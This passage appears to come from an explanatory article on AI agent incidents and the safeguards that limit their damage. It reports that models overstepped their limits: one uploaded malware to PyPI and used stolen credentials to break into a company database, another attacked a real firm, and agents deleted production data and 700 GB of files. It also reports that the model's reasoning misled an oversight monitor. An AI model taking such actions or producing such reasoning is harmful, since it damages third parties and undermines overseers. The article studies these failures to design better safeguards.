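More worryingly, the security incidents that Anthropic assessed show that a model may treat real harm as simulated. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

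Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation, but it later concluded that the reasoning was biased because the model had interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing. When researchers showed the same tool results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. They also restarted the model partway through the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

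Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. This suggests training agents to check whether they have permission, since that lesson applies whether or not the model can tell real systems from simulated ones.

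Anthropic does not know exactly where the biased reasoning came from. It did not become more common during the reinforcement learning runs the company examined, so the environments in those runs do not seem to have rewarded it directly. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced it on a test the company had kept out of training.

In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result may overstate how often they would attack real systems. But Mythos 5 had made the same statement about an environment that was real, so such statements are weak reassurance.

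The reasoning can also mislead monitoring software. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the harm as not real.

### Safeguards outside the model

A backup works the same way whether an agent deleted a file out of carelessness, out of malice, or because it thought the file was simulated. It raises $r$ without changing the model, so it still helps when training has failed in a way nobody has discovered.

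Such safeguards have to cover every route to the data. When the agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its dashboard, but the agent sent its request through software, and those requests took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both, so $d$ becomes the chance that someone notices within two days, which is far higher than the chance within nine seconds.

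Narrower permissions would also have helped. Crane complains that any Railway token could delete anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token did not make this option obvious. With a token restricted to the staging environment, the agent could not have deleted live data, however badly it judged the situation.

A confirmation step lowers the chance that a harmful command runs. If the agent attempts 10 harmful commands in 10,000 jobs and a person rejects nine of them, only one does damage. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. But if the agent asks for approval in one job out of 20, the person sees 500 requests, at most 10 of them harmful, and may start approving them without reading. Confirmation is more likely to work if the software reserves it for actions that are hard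 to undo.

Safeguards can fail too, and testing them can be dangerous. In August the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to write a script to clean up temporary files after other agents had finished. During a safety test of the script, Claude deleted 700 GB of Guillemot's data, including a week's work, according to *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (Tom's Hardware). Running the test on a disposable copy of the files would have prevented the loss.

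No backup can make people forget a secret or undo a payment that the recipient has already spent. For such acts $r$ is close to zero, so protection has to come from a lower $p$, from limits on what the agent can reach, or from stopping the act before it takes effect. After the false police tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny, it also acknowledged that alignment training alone is not yet sufficient. A business whose agents have to send emails or make payments cannot disconnect them, but its software can hold each message or payment for a few minutes so that a person or another program can cancel it.
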